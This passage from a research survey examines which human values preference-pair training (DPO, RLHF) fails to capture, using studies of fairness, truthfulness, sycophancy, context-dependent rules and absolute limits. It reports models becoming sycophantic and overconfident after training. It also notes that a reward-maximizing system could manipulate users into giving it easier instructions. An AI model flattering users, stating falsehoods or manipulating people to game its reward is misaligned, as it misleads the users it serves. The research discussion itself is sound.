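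NVIDIA's Nemotron models moved further in that direction. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training in many environments at once, followed by RLHF, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also keeps RLHF as a separate stage near the end. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts chat and safety into the same GRPO-style training as mathematics and programming, with 16 attempts at each prompt. NVIDIA then trained more than ten specialist models and had the main model learn from their token probabilities on its own answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) outlines a similar sequence for the larger of its two models. Neither the Ultra outline nor the 3.5 outline includes a DPO stage, although NVIDIA maintains a DPO trainer in its library.

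Other open developers still train directly on pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) has a DPO stage between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its developers first used better models to write the answers in their older preference data, which brought no improvement, but widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers did help. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the final set had 260,000 pairs, only 10,000 of them multi-turn. The paper also found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. A later stage without pairs therefore doesn't necessarily undo what a model learned from them.

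The developers of EngGPT2 and the Japanese model family LLM-jp-4 also trained on preference pairs. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the team left out any pair in which either side was longer than 64,000 tokens.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives a reason other than habit for using pairs. The model's developers built more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction-following and safety. They argue that a piece of writing rarely has one best version, so a model learns more from seeing which of two answers is better than from copying a single example. In their experience, preference training helps most when people can tell good answers from bad ones but can't list all the criteria. For the writing tasks, though, they scored the answers with a reward model and then reduced the scores to pairs.

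Image generation now uses a similar mix of methods. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares ten major technical reports published between April 2025 and April 2026 and finds that the reinforcement-learning stage they describe has settled on a combination of DPO and GRPO.

Pairs are therefore no longer central to some recipes, but training on them remains a common stage in others. The evidence doesn't support the claim that existing software locks everyone into the same format. A weaker effect is plausible for small teams, which rely more on other people's trainers and data than NVIDIA does.

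The move to GRPO also went fastest in mathematics and programming, where a program, rather than a person, can often check the answer. The move shows that developers will give up preference pairs for a clearly better source of rewards. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would do so to keep an annotator's reasons or doubts, because most of the new rewards don't come from annotators.

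## Which human values drop out

Some values can't be expressed in preference pairs, even when annotators judge carefully and the software keeps everything they report. Suppose an annotator wants a chatbot to write about women and men equally often, and has to choose between two stories, one about a female surgeon and one about a male surgeon. Neither story is fairer than the other, because the annotator's standard applies to all of the chatbot's stories together.

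### Fairness across many cases

Flanigan and Si call a value inseparable if the response that best serves it in one case depends on what the system does in other cases. Proportionality (giving each group its due share) and equal treatment (giving matching answers in matching cases) can both be inseparable. Flanigan and Si use an example with two goods and two recipients, but the arithmetic is the same for a chatbot that writes one story about a surgeon and one about a judge. Let balance be worth 1 if one story is about a woman and the other about a man, and 0 otherwise.

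| The judge is | Value if the surgeon is a woman | Value if the surgeon is a man | Gain from choosing the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A man | 1 | 0 | +1 |

An annotator who sees only the surgeon stories, and gives both possibilities for the judge equal weight, has equally strong reasons to choose the woman and the man. Flanigan and Si proved that if the reasons cancel like this in every comparison, people who care about a value give the same pattern of answers as people who don't, apart from the amount of random noise. Neither more comparisons nor a better learning method can then show how much people care about the value.

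Pairwise comparisons can miss most of what an annotator values. Suppose 90% of what the annotator cares about is balance, and the other 10% is a mild liking for stories about women. One story of each kind is then worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, and two stories about women are worth 0.10. But the comparisons reveal only the mild liking, so a program that relies on them will choose two stories about women.

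Some inseparable values do affect the answers, but misleadingly. Suppose the annotator wants 60% of the stories to be about women. Flanigan and Si measure proportionality as minus the sum of the squared gaps between actual and target shares. One story about a woman and one about a man score −0.02, two about women −0.32, and two about men −0.72. Making the surgeon a woman raises the score by 0.70 if the judge is a man and lowers it by 0.30 if the judge is a woman. The average is a gain of 0.20, so the annotator favors the woman in both comparisons. A program that learns from these choices writes only about women, although one story of each kind would be much closer to 60%.

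These examples assume a system that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A language model can vary its answers, so it could make half of its surgeons women. But if annotators split evenly between the two surgeon stories, the stories get equal scores, and training leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. A model that made 90% of its surgeons men would keep doing so. Annotators who knew about this imbalance could choose the story about a woman every time, but nothing in their labels would keep the share of women from rising past half.

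Equal treatment presents the same difficulty. If Anna and Adam ask for the same advice about a pay rise, an annotator who sees only Anna's conversation can't tell whether Adam got bolder advice. A developer could show annotators both conversations and ask whether the replies match. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret their comparisons, though they leave the details to future work. Most of their examples are high-stakes allocation decisions, such as who should receive a kidney, but their proof covers any comparison within a single case.

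### What people ask for and what they choose

Another way to find missing values is to ask people what they want before showing them any model responses. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when a survey question asked them to imagine instructing an AI model and describe, in two to five sentences, how it should and shouldn't behave.

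One researcher coded every answer against a list of values adapted from an existing framework. A second person independently coded 10% of the answers, and the two agreed moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.49). A language model also coded all of the answers, and its kappa with the first researcher was 0.51. That researcher had seen the model's results before coding the full set, so the comparison with the second person is the better check.

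Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Friendly helpfulness came next at 23%, followed by practical usefulness and politeness at 22% each. The answers averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

People also meant different things by truth. Some wanted all sides of a question, some wanted expert sources, and some wanted facts even if they were unpopular. If an annotator chose the "more truthful" answer, the preference pair wouldn't show which standard they had used.

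Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each factual claim. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Twice, the user picked the option with the most errors.

The study doesn't report whether those two users had asked for truthfulness in the survey, so it doesn't show that anyone acted against their stated wish. Two instances are also too few to estimate how often this happens. But they show how people could make a model less truthful without meaning to, since most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. One user, an expert on Italian comics, tested a model until it made something up. Another dismissed correct replies about the safety of COVID vaccines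 as propaganda. Fact-checking the answers before people choose would help users who miss an error, but probably not users who reject the correction.

### Sycophancy and long-term interests

Sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement, may please users at first and harm them later. For example, a user shows a model an itinerary for Rome that includes a museum visit on Monday. Reply A calls the plan perfect, and reply B points out that the museum is closed on Mondays. The user may prefer A at the time, but would prefer B a week later, after finding the museum closed.

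A preference pair can record a person's immediate judgment or a later one, but the later one is usually missing because developers ask people to choose as soon as they have read the answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the resulting training signal doesn't update automatically as users and the world change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a judgment recorded at one moment may misrepresent people's longer-term commitments.

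Recent experiments suggest that training a model to be pleasant can make it less reliable. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models to be warmer and more empathetic, and they became sycophantic and made substantially more errors. Arora and colleagues (2026) taught models several good values, and the models then flattered and validated users more. Many PRISM participants asked for a friendly model, and even more asked for a truthful one. If people notice warmth more easily than factual errors, their choices between answers will reward warmth more than accuracy.

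Preference training can increase sycophancy. As the previous section described, one Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. But many of that model's training pairs contrasted a strong model's answers with a weak one's, so the increase doesn't show that people like being flattered.

People also often want a model to admit when it is unsure. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, earlier research found that models' confidence closely matched their accuracy before post-training, but that they often became overconfident afterwards. Post-training has several stages, so preference data may be only part of the cause.

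This evidence shows that training can produce flattery and overconfidence. It is only indirect evidence that immediate choices conflict with long-term benefit, because it doesn't show how users fared later. In a more direct test, people would choose between two pieces of advice, act on the advice, and then choose again. A comparison group would choose twice without acting in between, because some people change their minds anyway.

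Even a judgment made months later can mislead, because a user who has got used to praise may still prefer the flattering reply. *Constructive Alignment* similarly argues that satisfying expressed preferences is a standard that can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that changes what they want.

### Rules that depend on the context

Many PRISM participants gave rules with exceptions. One wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and another would allow abusive language only on request. The survey question invited people to mention different contexts, so such rules may be less common when people aren't asked about context.

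Preference pairs can contain examples of a rule that depends on context. Suppose one user asks about a bill, and the annotator prefers a polite reply. Another user wants to practice dealing with a rude customer, and the annotator prefers a rude reply. The two pairs don't contradict each other, because the loss compares answers to the same prompt, and these users asked for different things.

Preference pairs don't state the exceptions to a value, such as being polite unless the user asks for rudeness. The model has to infer them from examples, which it can't do if nobody in the dataset asked for rudeness or if the deciding fact is missing from the prompt. Several participants wanted answers to suit the user's age. If the prompt doesn't give an age, one annotator may imagine a child and another an adult. They may then choose different answers, and the records will look like plain disagreement.

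Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, expect reward models to work within the context of the original judgments but doubt that they will generalize well beyond it. They discuss learning a separate score for each value and weighting these scores to suit the context, which users could choose by selecting a mode or writing an instruction. But a system that tries to maximize reward *across* contexts might then persuade users to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy.

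### Limits that should never be traded away

An absolute limit rules out an answer, however good it is in other ways. A preference pair doesn't show whether the losing answer crossed such a limit, because it records a dangerous answer's loss the same way as a slightly dull answer's loss.

Suppose a reward model adds one point for each useful detail and subtracts a penalty for instructions that would help a poisoner. In the training pairs, the dangerous answers have at most three more useful details than the safe ones, and the safe answer is always preferred. Training raises the penalty more and more slowly. At a penalty of 8, the closest of these pairs has a score gap of 5, where the slope of the loss is about 0.007. If a new dangerous answer has nine more useful details than the safe one, the reward model scores it one point higher.

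In practice, a large enough penalty may work almost as well as an absolute limit. But reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers, including kinds that never appeared in the training pairs, so it may find some that break the limit and still score well. A developer can avoid trading safety against helpfulness by treating the limit as a separate constraint, or by comparing answers on safety first and on helpfulness only if both pass.

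*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that prohibitions are a better foundation than preferences. When annotators compare answers, they weigh accuracy, tone, safety and many other qualities, and the best balance changes with the situation. According to the paper, no finite set of rules or examples can fully specify such a judgment.

But people also disagree about prohibitions. One PRISM participant wanted the model never to refuse to discuss a topic, and another wanted it never to recommend anything illegal or unfair. Of the 11% of participants who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them, and the rest had mixed feelings. One participant was frustrated that a model had refused to role-play coming out to a transphobic parent. Someone has to decide which limits are absolute and word them narrowly enough to allow requests like this one.

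### Sixty-six values in existing datasets

Preference datasets contain information about many values. Liu and colleagues reduced 211 behaviors from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models to 66 distinct values, including giving honest feedback on creative work, admitting uncertainty and discouraging excessive reliance on the model. A language model then checked 334,610 preference pairs from six public datasets. It counted a pair as relevant to a value if one answer clearly followed the value better than the other.

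| Dataset | Pairs checked | Relevant to at least one value |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 126,688 | 82% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | 93% |
| Anthropic HH | 42,537 | 86% |
| WildFeedback | 20,181 | 94% |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,162 | 90% |

Across all six datasets, 82% of pairs were relevant to at least one value. A total this high is unsurprising, because each pair could qualify through any of 66 values. If relevance to each value were independent and equally likely, a 2.6% chance per value would produce the same total.

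Liu and colleagues could assemble separate sets of 4,000 pairs for 49 of the values. They dropped the other 17 from preference training for lack of data. The datasets may still contain examples of those 17, because each pair could count towards only one value and the 4,000-pair requirement was a compromise between covering more values and having more data for each.

One experiment used DPO to train a separate model on preference pairs for each value, then tested each model in situations where two values conflicted. On average, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model closed 33% of the gap between its behavior before training and perfect adherence to the value it was trained on. Preference pairs can therefore teach many values, but the model's adherence to other values also shifted, up or down, by an average of 18%.

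The relevance test did not depend on which answer the original annotator had chosen. A pair counted as relevant to honest feedback even if the annotator preferred false praise to honest criticism. The study thus shows that the *texts* in these datasets differ in ways that can teach a value, but not that the annotators' choices supported that value.

The study also can't show whether the datasets contain fairness across cases, because it screened such values out. A language model removed any behavior that a reader couldn't recognize from a single exchange, including those that required comparing replies to several prompts. It also removed behaviors whose opposite a model would refuse to write, which excluded most absolute limits, such as never helping to make biological weapons. Only 106 of the 211 behaviors passed this screening, and 66 remained after unsuitable behaviors and duplicates were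 removed by hand.

### Whether preferences can measure values at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the problem lies in preferences themselves, not only in the fields missing from the data. A preference only ranks one option above another. People form preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty, health or beauty, so a method that learns only the ranking may extend it to new situations in ways those people would reject.

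Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that values always fit on one scale. Their example is someone who must choose between a democratic country, where they risk severe poverty, and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say that either option is better or that the two are equally good. A single score per option can't represent this. They suggest modeling such decisions in three steps: judge each option by each value separately, combine the judgments where the person is willing to, and only then choose.

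They still accept reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh comfort against time, so a single score can work. A single score is less suitable for a general assistant that helps someone with hard choices for years.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also interpret the annotators' choices differently. An annotator who decides which reply follows an instruction better is applying a standard for good replies, and may not personally want either one. On this view, RLHF already trains models to meet the standards of a role, even though most of the papers in the audit described earlier treat preferences as a proxy for values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate those standards openly. The standards could then include equal treatment, though someone would still have to check for it across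 several conversations.

Pattison, of Vanderbilt University, defends preference-based alignment, arguing that its supposed defects (the lack of fixed principles, the local trade-offs and the continual updating) are strengths when people disagree and circumstances are complex. Developers don't need a complete picture of the ideal AI to make progress, because they can target obvious harms directly and measure the improvement.

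This is a good argument against waiting for a perfect theory of human values, but a weaker defense of preference pairs. Updating works only if developers keep collecting new judgments, but many open models train on datasets that are years old. Developers also have to notice an obvious harm before they can target it, and nobody can notice unequal treatment by looking at one conversation.

*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, makes a more radical objection, that even coherent and legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes aligning AI with what people want when they reflect, such as accuracy instead of flattery. This is consistent with PRISM, where a large share of participants asked for truthfulness. But people still disagree after reflecting, as their different ideas of truth show. A developer who claims to know what users would want on reflection can also more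 easily overrule what they say they want.

### Other ways values enter a model

A value missing from the preference data may still be present in the model. Liu and colleagues also trained models on demonstrations, using 5,000 model-written examples for each of the 66 values, including the 17 that had too few preference pairs. A model can also learn values from its pretraining text.

Written principles are another route. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, then trains on the revisions. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) derives principles from people's reasons for their choices. It instructs a language model to combine several reasons into one general principle and not to highlight contextual details. This may produce clear principles, but it could remove the exceptions that many PRISM participants cared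 about.

Developers can also put instructions in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the conversation begins. They can state a rule there in one sentence, such as "Never sound human unless the user asks", but would need many examples to teach it through preference pairs.

Some of these methods still rely on pairwise comparisons. Under one of Anthropic's published principles, the model picks the response that a non-western audience is least likely to find harmful or offensive. If a model applies a principle of equal treatment this way, by comparing two answers in one conversation, it can't check how other cases were treated, and neither can a human annotator. Written principles preserve fairness across cases only if the model or annotator applies them to several cases at once.

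The most direct way to check whether a model has a value is to test its behavior. To test for equal treatment, a developer can send matched requests from Anna and Adam many times and compare the replies. A single test isn't enough, because a model can abandon a value under pressure. Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of a model, each on a different set of six values. They then added to the conversation a reply that violated one of those values, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask for more. Models were more likely to return to their trained behavior when their six values had similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43.
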